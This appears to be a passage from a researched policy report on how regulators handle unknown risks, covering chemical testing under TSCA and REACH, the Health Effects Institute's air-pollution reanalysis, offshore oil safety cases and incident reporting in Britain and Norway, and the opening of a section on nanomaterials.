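Before the EPA could order a manufacturer to test a chemical, it had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", or that companies made a lot of it and substantial amounts reached people or the environment. The agency had to set out these findings in a formal rule, which manufacturers could challenge in court. In 1988 a federal appeals court agreed that the EPA did not need proof of harm, but it required more than a theoretical reason for suspicion, and the agency often had nothing more when it lacked toxicity data.

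The manufacturer of a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before production and submit any data it already had, but it did not have to generate new data. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that companies seldom tested new chemicals voluntarily. EPA scientists therefore estimated the toxicity of many chemicals from that of molecules with a similar structure. This method works poorly for unfamiliar materials, including some nanomaterials.

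A company that learned of a substantial risk had to report it to the EPA. This made it riskier to hide a bad result, but it also gave companies a reason not to look for one.

The EPA seldom used its testing powers. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) reports that fourteen years after the Act passed, the agency had complete test data for six chemicals and had not finished assessing them. The EPA and its advisory committee on testing had selected less than 1% of the more than 60,000 chemicals on the official inventory. GAO found that by 2006 the EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews in 1979, or less than one in 300.

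GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2013) reports that the EPA had ordered companies to test another 34 chemicals since 2009. The EPA could take three to five years to complete a testing rule, and companies then needed two to two and a half years to do the tests, so the agency could wait more than seven years for results.

These figures count only the tests that the EPA required, so other chemicals may have been studied without a requirement. In 1998 the EPA reviewed the public data on chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. It found a full set of basic toxicity data for 7% of them and none for 43%. The agency then asked companies to fill the gaps voluntarily. The programme covered about 2,800 chemicals, but by 2006 there were still more than 200 for which no company had agreed to provide data.

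Even good data did not guarantee that the EPA could restrict a chemical. The agency had to show that the risk was unreasonable after weighing the costs, and had to choose the least burdensome rule that would work. Asbestos was among the best-studied hazards, and the EPA spent ten years on a ban, but in 1991 an appeals court threw out most of it for failing to meet this standard.

### Why a firm may choose not to know

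Suppose that the firm in the earlier example, which earns 40 from a product with a 0.3 chance of being dangerous, can never lose more than 20. If it sells the product untested, it expects to pay 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13, which leaves it 27. If a test would lead the regulator to ban the product when it is dangerous, the firm would make 30 if the product is safe and nothing if it isn't, or 21 on average. The test is worth 18 to society but would leave the firm 6 worse off, even if somebody else paid for it.

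A firm that avoids the test for this reason is practising strategic ignorance, which means choosing not to investigate a risk because the answer could bring costs or restrictions. A firm can have this motive even if it does not suspect that its product is dangerous, because it is already selling the product and only a bad result would change that.

Even a firm with nothing to fear from a study's results may leave others to pay for it, since publication also benefits those who paid nothing. In *Information Economics and Chemical Toxicity* (1989), the legal scholar Mary Lyndon argued that the law could produce better and more abundant data if it were designed with more attention to the economic principles that influence research. The article also examined the right-to-know laws of the time, which made companies disclose some of the chemicals they handled or released. Such laws spread existing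 information but do not fill gaps where no study has been done.

Wagner's *Using Competition-Based Regulation to Bridge the Toxics Data Gap* (2008) likewise describes how little American regulators know about chemical hazards. In a 2004 article, she argued that environmental laws mostly fail to require the missing research. But she also argued that companies often know more than anyone else about the harm they may be causing, and that they sometimes conceal it or manufacture doubt about it. In 2005, for example, DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement with the EPA over PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon. The EPA alleged that DuPont had failed for years to report what it knew, including evidence that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby.

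Some cases that look like shared ignorance are therefore ordinary information asymmetry. GAO's counts cannot distinguish the two, because when a test result is missing, the company may never have run the test or may have run it and not disclosed the result.

In 2008 Wagner proposed letting manufacturers prove to the EPA that their products were safer than a competitor's and advertise the finding. This would give manufacturers a reason to test. In the example, suppose customers would pay extra for a product that had passed the test. Seven in ten products would pass, so the extra payment would have to exceed about 8.6 per passing product to offset the expected loss of 6, before counting the cost of the test. The scheme would therefore work best where customers care a good deal about safety and can tell the products apart, and less well for a chemical that only other factories buy.

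### Liability for unknown risks

If the firm in the example had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would buy the test itself. Shavell (1992) makes the general argument in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm even if it was careful, so it bears the full cost of remaining ignorant and has the right incentive to investigate. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so its incentive depends on whether courts treat a failure to investigate as careless.

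Toxic chemicals rarely meet the conditions for this result. A firm may be unable to pay full damages, which Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, calls the judgment-proof problem. Cancers may also appear decades after exposure, when the company no longer exists.

The rules of proof further discourage companies from studying their chemicals. A person who sues normally has to show that the chemical can cause the disease. Without studies the claim is likely to fail, so a company that pays for research may produce evidence that is used against it. In 1997 the legal scholar Margaret Berger proposed making companies liable without this proof if they had not adequately investigated their products. This would give companies a financial reason to investigate, but they would also have to compensate some people whose illnesses had other causes.

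Lawyers disagree even more about risks that no reasonable research would have revealed. In 1982 New Jersey's supreme court held that asbestos makers could be liable for failing to warn of a danger even if nobody could have discovered it at the time. The judges thought this would encourage companies to invest in safety research. But two years later the court allowed a drug maker to defend itself by proving that it could not have known of the danger. The European Union's 1985 directive on product liability gave producers a similar defence, which member states could choose to exclude. The directive that replaces it on December 9, 2026 keeps the defence.

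Its supporters argue that a company cannot guard against a danger it has no way to discover, so making it pay would raise the cost of new products without making them safer. The argument is convincing for a hazard like ozone depletion, whose mechanism nobody had thought of, but much less so where an affordable test existed and nobody ran it. A court may have to decide decades later which of these happened, and the company will have a strong incentive to say the danger could not have been discovered.

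### Moving the burden of proof

A regulator can also change what happens to products that nobody has tested. The table shows what the firm in the example would earn under three rules, before paying for the test, if it could lose at most 20.

| Rule | Profit without a test | Profit with a test | Value of the test to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested products allowed, no action on results | 27 | 27 | 0 |
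| Untested products allowed, dangerous ones banned | 27 | 21 | −6 |
| Untested and dangerous products both banned | 0 | 21 | 21 |

REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, came into force in 2007 and applies a version of the rule in the last row, under the heading "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on the substance's hazards. More data is required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Companies that register the same substance must share the results of animal tests and divide the cost, so each has less reason to wait for another to pay.

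The rule can drive worthwhile low-volume chemicals off the market, and the tonnage bands limit this effect. Suppose a chemical sells in such small amounts that its benefits and harms are a tenth of those in the example. Testing it would be worth at most 2.1 to the firm. If the test cost 10, the firm would drop the chemical, although selling it untested would bring society an expected gain of 0.3. Lighter requirements for small tonnages keep some of these chemicals on the market but produce less information about them.

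Companies had to register chemicals already on the European market by staggered deadlines, the last of them in 2018. By then they had registered about 21,500 substances, far more than the EPA had obtained data on through its testing rules, but many of the files were poor. Companies wrote the files themselves and could often use data on similar substances instead of running a new test. German authorities who screened files on the highest-volume chemicals judged about a third of them deficient. The European agency originally had to check only 5% of the files for compliance, and the EU raised the minimum to 20% in 2020. A firm that must produce data to stay on the market has a strong interest in reassuring results, so someone else has to check the data's quality.

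In 1986, California's Proposition 65 moved part of the burden of proof to businesses. They must warn people before exposing them to a listed carcinogen unless they can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. A company that doesn't know the risk has to give the warning, so it benefits if someone establishes a safe level.

Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in June 2016. The EPA can now order the tests it needs to evaluate a chemical without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous or issuing a formal rule. It must decide on each new chemical before it goes on sale and evaluate existing ones by fixed deadlines. But an untested chemical already in use can stay on the market until the EPA evaluates it, so the amended law is still much less strict than the European rule.

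In January 2021 the EPA used its new power to order tests of nine chemicals, and in 2024 it banned chrysotile asbestos, the only form still in use in the United States. But GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency had missed most of its deadlines for both new and existing chemicals since 2016, partly because it had planned its workforce badly.

### Research that both sides pay for

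In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require vehicle makers to test the health effects of their vehicles' emissions. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, recalls that the EPA and the industry were on poor terms and produced "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to look for something better, and in 1980 they launched the Health Effects Institute (HEI). Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. Greenbaum was HEI's president when he gave this account.

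The EPA and the worldwide motor industry each provide half of HEI's core funds. They must also agree on its board, and they suggest priorities for its five-year research plans, but they have no further say in the science. The board appoints a research committee without consulting the sponsors, and this committee selects studies by open competition and oversees them. A separate review committee, which plays no part in selecting or overseeing the studies, examines every final report and writes a commentary on it. HEI publishes all results with their commentaries, whether or not the results show harm. It takes no positions on policy because its board fears that people would read later results as a defence of an earlier position.

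GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), an early outside review, reports that officials from both the EPA and the industry considered HEI's work credible and objective, and that the EPA got two dollars of research for each dollar it spent. HEI had completed only four projects by then and had 49 under way, so this was mostly a judgment of the arrangement rather than the results. The EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to its current decisions. GAO suggested more open dialogue between the EPA and HEI, which might raise the share of highly relevant research but would also involve a sponsor more closely in choosing studies.

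Air pollution suited joint research better than most industrial chemicals would have. The 24 vehicle and engine makers that funded HEI in 1986 all sold products with similar exhaust gases, so a study of diesel fumes would not reveal one company's secrets or favour its rivals. There are tens of thousands of industrial chemicals, and their makers have fewer research questions in common. The vehicle and engine makers also had a legal duty to do research of some kind, so they could not save money by doing none.

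### The reanalysis of 2000

HEI's best-known work began with a dispute over other researchers' data. In the 1990s two groups of researchers linked deaths to fine particles, which measure 2.5 micrometres across or less and come largely from burning fuel. In the Harvard Six Cities Study (1993), Dockery and colleagues followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. Death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, after allowing for differences such as smoking. Pope and colleagues (1995) followed 552,138 adults whom the American Cancer Society had enrolled in 1982, and found a 17% difference in death rates between the most and least polluted cities over seven years.

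Pollution varied more between cities in the Cancer Society study than in the Six Cities study, so its estimate for a given increase in pollution was lower than these percentages suggest. For each additional 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air, the increase in death rates works out at about 13% in the Six Cities study and 7% in the Cancer Society study.

When the EPA used the two studies to support new limits on fine particles in 1997, industry and members of Congress demanded the underlying data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Critics also raised scientific objections, such as that poverty might explain the higher death rates in polluted cities, or that participants' smoking habits might have changed after they enrolled. The studies had already passed review by journals and by the EPA's scientific advisers (Health Effects Institute, 2001), but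 neither review had satisfied the critics. Harvard and the Cancer Society asked the Institute to organise an independent reanalysis and agreed to open their data to a team of its choosing.

*Extended Follow-Up and Spatial Analysis of the American Cancer Society Study* (Krewski, Jerrett and colleagues, 2009) describes how it worked. An expert panel ran a competition and picked a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team began work after the board's approval in November 1997. The expert panel supervised the team, an advisory board of scientists and interested parties assisted, and a special panel of HEI's review committee examined the results.

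The team first checked a sample of the original records and tried to reproduce the published numbers. The Six Cities files were missing some periods of observation, and restoring them added 14 deaths, but the team still reproduced virtually all the results, including the 26% difference. It then tried other statistical models and added information about the cities. The link between particles and deaths persisted, though it became smaller and less certain in some models that allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities. The link was also weaker among people with more education, and sulphur dioxide, a gas that often accompanies the particles, was itself strongly associated with deaths.

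The reanalysis answered the suspicion that the original researchers had mishandled their data or had obtained their result only by choosing a convenient model. It could not fix weaknesses in the data. Cancer Society volunteers had enrolled their own friends and relatives, who may not have resembled the general population. The Six Cities study compared only six levels of pollution. Reanalyzing existing records also could not prove that the particles caused the deaths.

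Longer studies took up some of these questions. Krewski and colleagues followed the Cancer Society group to 2000 and again found more deaths where particle levels were higher, with the strongest link for heart disease caused by reduced blood supply. Within Los Angeles, the risks were nearly three times those in earlier analyses, but within New York City overall mortality did not rise with pollution. HEI's review committee thought exposure probably varied too little across New York to show an effect. It also warned that no single study could establish cause. Lepeule, Laden and colleagues (2012), in *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality*, extended the Six Cities study to 2009, when the air was cleaner, and still found the association. *Ambient Particulate Matter Air Pollution Exposure and Mortality*, which used a different American group, did not find the earlier pattern with education.

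HEI also published results that were somewhat favorable to its industrial sponsors. In a study of the 90 largest American cities, researchers estimated that deaths rose by 0.5% for each additional 10 micrograms of particles on a given day, half of an earlier combined estimate. In 2002 they discovered that their statistical software had inflated the figure. HEI published the corrected estimate, which was between 0.2% and 0.3%. A laboratory that worked for only one side would have had more trouble persuading the other that such an error was honest.

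The political argument over the original studies continued. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes how critics attacked the Six Cities work as "secret science". In January 2021 the EPA issued a rule that gave less weight to studies whose data were not open to independent validation, and a court struck it down within weeks. An independent team had already examined the full Six Cities data and confirmed the findings, but opponents of the regulations still had reasons to dispute the evidence.

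### The institute in 2026

HEI still operates, but its main EPA grant has shrunk. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) reports an award of $25 million for 2015 to 2020. The five-year grant that began in September 2025 is worth $15 million, according to HigherGov, a database of government awards, which is 40% less before adjusting for inflation. HEI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows that EPA grants for the air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributed $5.3 million. EPA contracts for energy research rose from $2.4 million to $5.1 million over the same period, so the agency's total contribution increased, but more of it paid for work outside the original programme. HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received that year.

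The Health Effects Institute's *Announcements* (2026) show it taking applications for research awards in November and planning a conference for April 2027. Its findings may now have less influence in Washington. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that in January the EPA decided to stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets limits on air pollution. The agency is still paying for research into health effects.

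## Offshore oil: safety cases and incident reports, 1988–2018

Disasters on oil platforms are too rare to study the way researchers could study fine particles, by counting deaths in many cities over many years. A platform may run for a decade without a serious accident, and both its operator and the government may come to regard it as safe. Piper Alpha, in the British North Sea, had produced oil for more than eleven years when explosions and fire destroyed it on July 6, 1988, killing 167 people.

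During the day, workers had taken a safety valve off a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate that did not seal it. When another pump failed that evening, the night crew started the first one without knowing its safety valve was missing. Gas condensate leaked out and exploded. The walls between sections could hold back a fire but not a blast, and pipelines from other platforms kept feeding the flames. Many of the crew waited for rescue in the living quarters, where smoke killed them.

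Occidental, which ran the platform, had received a warning that a long gas fire could destroy it. The workers who removed the valve knew it was missing. A government inspector had visited in June but did not discover how carelessly the crew used the written permits meant to inform each shift of the other's repairs. Much of the necessary knowledge existed but did not reach the people who had to act on it.

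Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. He recommended that the operator of every installation submit a safety case, a document showing that it had identified the major hazards and had them under control. Detailed government rules had encouraged companies to check only whether they complied, and Cullen wanted them to make sure for themselves that their platforms were safe. The government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. From November 1995, no installation could operate unless the Executive had accepted its safety case. Operators must now update the document every five years.

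Before Cullen's inquiry, Britain had required documents like the safety case from nuclear plants since the years after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and from large chemical plants since 1984. Railways and military equipment followed in the 1990s, and some AI developers have since borrowed the format.

### How an assurance case works

A safety case is a type of assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The structure draws heavily on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in 1958 broke everyday arguments down into a claim, the evidence for it, the reason the evidence supports it, and the conditions under which that reason fails. In the 1990s, Tim Kelly and others at the University of York developed a way to diagram these arguments so that a reviewer could trace each claim to its evidence.

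Some platforms receive gas through a pipeline from the seabed. The operator of one might claim that a fire from this pipeline will make the crew's refuge unusable less than once in 1,000 years, a limit that British guidance has used. The operator would argue that the refuge is in danger only if the pipeline leaks badly near the platform and the equipment then fails to detect the gas or close the emergency valve.

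The operator needs evidence for each part. Suppose past records suggest one such leak every 50 years, or 0.02 a year. For the equipment, the operator could use test results like those Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil (2026), collects from the industry. On the average Norwegian platform in 2025, gas detectors failed 0.5% of their tests, and emergency pipeline valves failed to close in 1.3% of theirs. The chance that at least one of the two fails is 1 − 0.995 × 0.987, or about 1.8%. The refuge would be in danger 0.02 × 0.018 = 0.00036 times a year, or about once in 2,800 years, so the claim holds.

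The calculation assumes that this platform's equipment is as good as the average and works as well in an emergency as in a test. It also assumes that no single event, such as an explosion, disables both the detectors and the valves. A good safety case includes these assumptions so that a reviewer can question them.

It also reports evidence against the claim. Norwegian platforms averaged 12 closure tests on these valves in 2025. If the valves on the operator's own platform failed two of 12 tests, their failure rate would be about 17%, the refuge would be in danger about once in 290 years, and the claim would fail. The operator can repair the valves and repeat the tests, but valves that still failed one time in ten would have a 28% chance of passing all 12.

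British law requires the operator to keep reducing risk, even after meeting the limit, until the cost of further measures is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But neither the limit nor this duty helps with a leak that nobody has thought of. An engineer writing a safety case for Piper Alpha could have counted leaks from pipes and valves correctly and still left out the possibility of a night crew starting a pump without its safety valve.

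### The case against safety cases

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The design had contained this danger for decades, and he thought a careful safety case would have revealed it.

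Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and that neither the ministry nor its independent adviser had checked the work properly. The people involved generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that the safety case format encourages this mistake, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe while they could still change the design, since a safety case written afterwards adds little protection. Leveson also pointed out that hardly anyone had tested whether safety cases reduce accidents.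 The question had become urgent in the United States, where some people wanted to adopt safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010.

Defenders of the method accept much of this. Haddon-Cave himself recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having organisations write their own, and renaming them "risk cases". John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argued in 2015 that every approval depends on some argument, even when a regulator only checks compliance with a standard, and that critics can attack an argument more easily once it is written down. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University proposed that a case start from doubts. Its writers list every reason they can think of why the claim might be false, try to eliminate each one, and report how many they eliminated, such as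 three out of five.

Listing doubts should reduce the bias that worried Leveson, provided that the people looking for doubts do not need the safety case to be accepted. An operator that cannot produce oil until the regulator accepts its case has a reason to list doubts that are easy to eliminate, much as a chemical company may prefer not to run a test. The score also counts only the doubts that someone has raised, so an argument can eliminate all five of its listed doubts and still be wrong.

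The accident record does not settle the dispute. No disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha has occurred in British waters since 1988. But Norway's regulator, Havtil, does not approve safety cases, and Norway has had no major accident on an offshore installation since 1990 by Havtil's definition.

### Why plans need incident reports

Sabel and colleagues assume that any safety plan will be wrong somewhere. They trace much of the uncertainty to the way specialised suppliers and their customers now design and make products together, which speeds up innovation but creates hazards that no single firm can see. In one of their examples, General Motors fitted a new airbag, which worked as its supplier intended, in cars with a faulty ignition switch. The switch sometimes disabled the airbag just as the car crashed, and it took about a decade to identify the fault.

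A firm that understands its risks can use that knowledge to resist expensive rules. Without it, the firm has less of a strategic advantage over its regulator and more to gain from studying the risks. Firms in the same industry also share an interest in preventing disasters, because an accident at one damages the reputation of all, and each can learn from another's failure before repeating it.

Suppose a common but faulty procedure has a 10% chance of causing a minor incident at any one company in a given year. If ten companies share their incident reports, the chance that they receive at least one warning that year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, compared with 10% for a company on its own.

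Sabel and colleagues therefore argue that the regulator should require each firm to plan how it will reduce the risks of a proposed operation, test whether the measures work, and record the results. The plan should also state what those risks are. Because the plans will miss something, the regulator should also make sure that the industry has an incident-reporting system, in which firms record failures that could have led to a catastrophe, trace them to their root causes, and warn others who might face the same danger. Somebody then has to check that those others respond and that designers correct the fault in the next generation of equipment. Sabel and colleagues call this regulation experimentalist because regulators treat the rules as provisional and revise them as failures come to light.

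In 2003, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out a theory of the first task, which they called management-based regulation. When firms differ too much for one rule to fit them all, and the regulator cannot easily observe what they do, it can require them to plan. A 1989 Massachusetts law required firms to plan how to use and produce fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans. Supporters expected managers to act anyway once they discovered changes that saved money.

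In 2007, Lori Bennear found that the duty to plan had cut toxic releases by 30% in Massachusetts and 13 other states with similar laws, but only for the first six years. Sabel and colleagues conclude that firms find opportunities once, when they plan, and then stop looking unless they also have to act and report the results. A simpler explanation that also fits is that firms made the cheap reductions first and then ran out of them, in which case a duty to report would have added less.

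Incident reporting has a longer record in industries where accidents are rare and severe. American nuclear plants must report potentially dangerous events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which warns other plants, and peer reviewers assess how those plants respond. Under a programme that began in 1997, airline employees report their own departures from procedure in return for lenient treatment. A committee with members from the airline, the union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must agree on how to handle each report, and if it can't, the FAA decides. Without leniency, the authorities would probably never hear of most of these errors, because no senior manager or inspector was there to see them.

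Near misses are useful because disasters provide so little data. If each of 100 platforms has a one in 1,000 chance of disaster a year, a regulator can expect one disaster per decade, and it could take several decades to notice that the risk had doubled. But the regulator has to count the right kind of incident, because slips and falls have different causes from explosions. BP's Texas City refinery had a very low rate of personal injuries before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005, and investigators found that BP had taken the low rate as a sign that the plant was under control.

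Charles Perrow's 1984 theory of normal accidents casts doubt on the whole approach. It holds that some technologies are so complex and closely connected that catastrophes are inevitable, and that added safety devices make matters worse by adding complexity. Sabel and colleagues answer that nuclear power, Perrow's main example, has proved remarkably safe, and that some oil companies are persistently much better than others at preventing leaks. The second point is more persuasive, because companies using similar technology would not differ so much if accidents depended on the technology alone.

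They also acknowledge that many firms will not cooperate. Capable companies may prefer to build their own reporting systems and keep their methods from competitors, while weaker ones may not want outsiders to see their problems. Some critics see cooperation with industry as surrendering public authority to private companies.

### What happened in Norway

Norway's early offshore rules prescribed equipment in detail. After the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed workers, capsized in 1980 and killed 123 people, the government changed its approach. *The HSE regime in the Norwegian petroleum industry* (Norwegian Government, 2018) explains that most rules now state the result a company must achieve and let it choose the means. The Petroleum Safety Authority, which became Havtil in 2024, must consent before an operator starts using an installation. It describes this consent as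 an expression of confidence rather than an approval. According to Sabel and colleagues, the authority avoids endorsing any solution because companies might then stop looking for a better one. The oil ministry, however, does approve plans for developing a field, after hearing the safety authorities' assessment.

In Norway, the operator also remains liable for any damage. This liability, which economists often recommend for catastrophic risks, did not prevent the near misses described below.

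Around 2000 the unions said cost cutting had made the industry more dangerous, while the companies said safety had never been better. *Dialogue in asymmetrical power relations* (Forseth and Rosness, 2018) describes how the authorities set up a project to build a common view of the risk. The resulting survey has appeared every year since 2001. Companies supply the data, specialists assess them, and a forum of employers, unions and officials comments on the method and results. Like the reanalysis of the Six Cities data, the survey gives both sides findings that neither produced alone.

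The authority added new measures as it learned. A production well should have two working barriers between the oil or gas and the surrounding rock. In a 2006 pilot study of seven operators, the authority found that 18% of these pairs were impaired. Neither the authority nor the operators had known the industry-wide figure, although each operator could have examined its own wells. After the study, the authority began rating wells from green to red in its annual survey, and the operators set up a forum to improve training, documents and standards for well barriers.

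In November 2004, gas escaped from a well and came up through the seabed under Snorre A, a platform operated by Statoil, the largest Norwegian oil company. In May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, gas from the reservoir reached Statoil's Gullfaks C platform, and only a favourable wind dispersed it. Sabel and colleagues attribute both incidents to the same kinds of failure to pass information properly within Statoil and between it and its suppliers. The regulator had demanded improvements after Snorre A but had not helped the company make them, and Statoil's repeated reforms apparently caused more confusion.

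According to the article, this was partly due to how the authority worked. It dealt with each main operator separately, though contractors and service companies did much of the work. It also put too much weight on calculations made before an operation began. These calculations use past failure rates, which may come from different conditions. The Gulf of Mexico had 50,000 offshore wells, but only 41 were high-temperature, high-pressure wells like the one Deepwater Horizon was drilling. One blowout is a rate of 0.002% among all the wells and 2.4% among the 41, about 1,200 times as high, and the failure data do not show which group to use.

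In 2015 the authority changed its definition of risk from probability combined with consequences to "the consequences of the activities, with associated uncertainties". Standal, Holen and colleagues (2023), in *An uncertain risk concept?*, interviewed 12 risk specialists at four oil companies about the change. Most said it had made little difference to their methods. Some found it easier to tell managers about gaps in their own knowledge, because they could point to the authority's definition.

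The industry's joint study of gas and oil leaks, which produced more practical results, examined 33 leaks from 2008 to 2012 for which companies had written thorough reports. Equipment failure caused about 20% of them, and people working on the equipment caused about 60%. Of the faulty work, 59% went wrong during preparation, for example because someone used a drawing that did not match the installed equipment, and 27% went wrong during the work itself. Installing better valves or telling workers to be more careful would not have prevented most of these leaks. The companies turned the findings into a common guideline and a standard questionnaire for later investigations.

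Drilling managers also met to discuss losses of well control and published ten detailed cases for others to learn from. But companies could decide whether to take part, what to disclose and whether to change anything in response. Sabel and colleagues suggest that the authority could make participation compulsory by reinterpreting companies' existing duties. Their Norwegian evidence shows that pooling reports can reveal causes that a risk calculation would miss, but not that compulsory reporting would work better, because Norway had not tried it. They also leave open whether the new arrangements would last.

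### Judging the designers

The Norwegian authority mostly examined companies' management systems and left technical choices to the companies. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, Downer (2009) argues that regulators of complex technology can hardly avoid doing something like this. His example is the FAA's certification of new aircraft designs.

Even a simple test requires difficult judgments. To find out whether an engine can survive hitting birds, testers run it at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon at 200 knots. The airline pilots' association objected that aircraft often fly faster than this at low altitude. The FAA replied that a faster bird would put less stress on the most vulnerable part of the blade. Who is right depends on how the blade breaks, which specialists also dispute. An aircraft has many systems, each with many such tests, and the people best able to judge them have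 usually spent years working on the design.

The FAA appoints engineers employed by the manufacturers to check much of the work on its behalf. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of these designees grew by 330% while the FAA's own certification staff grew by 31%, raising the number of designees per staff member from about three to 11. The FAA delegated nearly all the certification of the Boeing 747-400's advanced flight management system because its staff did not know the system well enough. Downer concludes that, in practice, the agency assesses the people who build aircraft instead of the aircraft.

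Manufacturers' engineers know more than the FAA in these cases, so they do not share the regulator's ignorance. But the older theory of regulation does not quite fit either, because much of what the engineers know comes from experience and they could not simply write it in a report. A regulator may have no better option than to decide whom to trust.

This approach is dangerous because it relies on disclosure by people who have a reason to withhold bad news. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing's employees, and a congressional investigation found that Boeing had concealed important information about a new flight-control system from the agency. The FAA could have understood the main facts if Boeing had disclosed them.

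### Trust and verification in Norway

Norwegian regulators told interviewers that they trusted the companies but were not naive about it. Officials at their ministry were less sure, and one said they were "impressed, but a little worried". In January 2019, Norway's Office of the Auditor General (2019) concluded that the regulator had trusted companies too much in several cases.

One case was Goliat, an oil platform run by the Italian company Eni. The authority repeatedly found poor control of equipment that could ignite gas, but it let production begin in 2016 without checking that Eni had met the authority's conditions. Eni said it had corrected the serious faults, but it had not. The authority halted production only in autumn 2017, after someone reported concerns about the electrical system.

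The auditors also examined five serious incidents between 2004 and 2016 at operations run by Statoil (renamed Equinor in 2018), the company responsible for more than 70% of Norwegian petroleum activity. The incidents shared many underlying causes. After the Gullfaks C incident in 2010 and others in 2012 and 2016, the authority ordered the company to work out why its earlier measures had failed, but did not do enough to check whether the company had complied. The industry had recorded and investigated its failures, in line with the theory of incident reporting, but Statoil still repeated them.

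The minister responsible replied that the auditors had chosen unusually demanding projects that did not represent the regulator's work as a whole. The auditors agreed that they had picked cases in need of attention, but noted that the regulator had followed these more closely than most. Their sample shows that close supervision could fail when the regulator relied on companies' own statements, though it cannot show how often supervision failed across the industry.

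The authority has since become stricter. It issued between one and nine orders a year from 2013 to 2017, and by 2018 it had never reported a company to the police. In 2025, according to Havtil, it issued 25 orders and made one police report. Maintenance and the technical condition of installations accounted for the most orders.

Havtil's annual survey shows that the number of near misses that could have become major accidents fell from 120 in 2002 to between 30 and 40 a year recently. Most of the fall came before 2013, so stricter enforcement after the audit cannot explain it. Some reporting is still incomplete. Companies failed to file the required form for 60% of the offshore injuries in 2025, and Havtil learned of these only while checking its data.

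According to the same survey, the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled in 2025, although the part most critical to safety shrank somewhat. On the drilling rig Deepsea Bollsta, a mixture of water and gas burst up through the drill floor, and the gas spread quickly to several areas. More than 40% of the workers who answered the 2025 questionnaire said poor maintenance had made their workplaces less safe.

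## Nanomaterials and other novel materials: voluntary reports and shared testing, 2004–2026

Offshore regulators can learn from near misses because a gas leak is obvious and investigators can usually trace its cause. The harm from a material may not be noticeable at first. Workers who breathed asbestos often fell ill decades later, after builders had put it into houses, schools and ships around the world. In the early 2000s, companies began selling many products that contained nanomaterials, and nobody knew whether any of these materials would prove as dangerous as asbestos.

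A nanomaterial has at least one dimension between about 1 and 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Sunscreen makers use titanium dioxide particles of this size because they block ultraviolet light but are too small to look white on the skin. Makers of tennis rackets and bicycle frames add carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, for strength. Silver nanoparticles kill bacteria in wound dressings and socks.

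### Familiar substances, unfamiliar properties

Industry had sold titanium dioxide, silver and carbon for generations and knew a good deal about their effects, but much of this knowledge did not apply to nanoparticles. GAO reviewed the research in 2010 and gave gold as an example. Gold is normally yellow and barely reactive, but gold nanoparticles can be any colour from red to black and can be highly reactive.

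Part of the explanation is that chemical reactions take place at a particle's surface, and smaller particles have more surface area for their mass. A sphere of diameter d has a surface area of 6/d for each unit of volume, so a gram of particles 10 nanometres across has 100 times the surface area of a gram of the same material in particles 1,000 nanometres across. It also contains a million times as many particles. Toxicologists normally measure a dose by its mass, but in experiments with titanium dioxide on rats and mice, surface area seemed a better basis for comparing particles of different sizes. Small particles may also reach deeper into the lungs and pass into cells, although they often clump together, which makes this harder.

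A material's shape can affect its toxicity as much as its size can. Some carbon nanotubes are long and thin, like asbestos fibres. Graphite is also carbon, but tests on it could not show what such nanotubes would do in the lungs. Even two batches of nanotubes may differ in toxicity if their makers used different processes.

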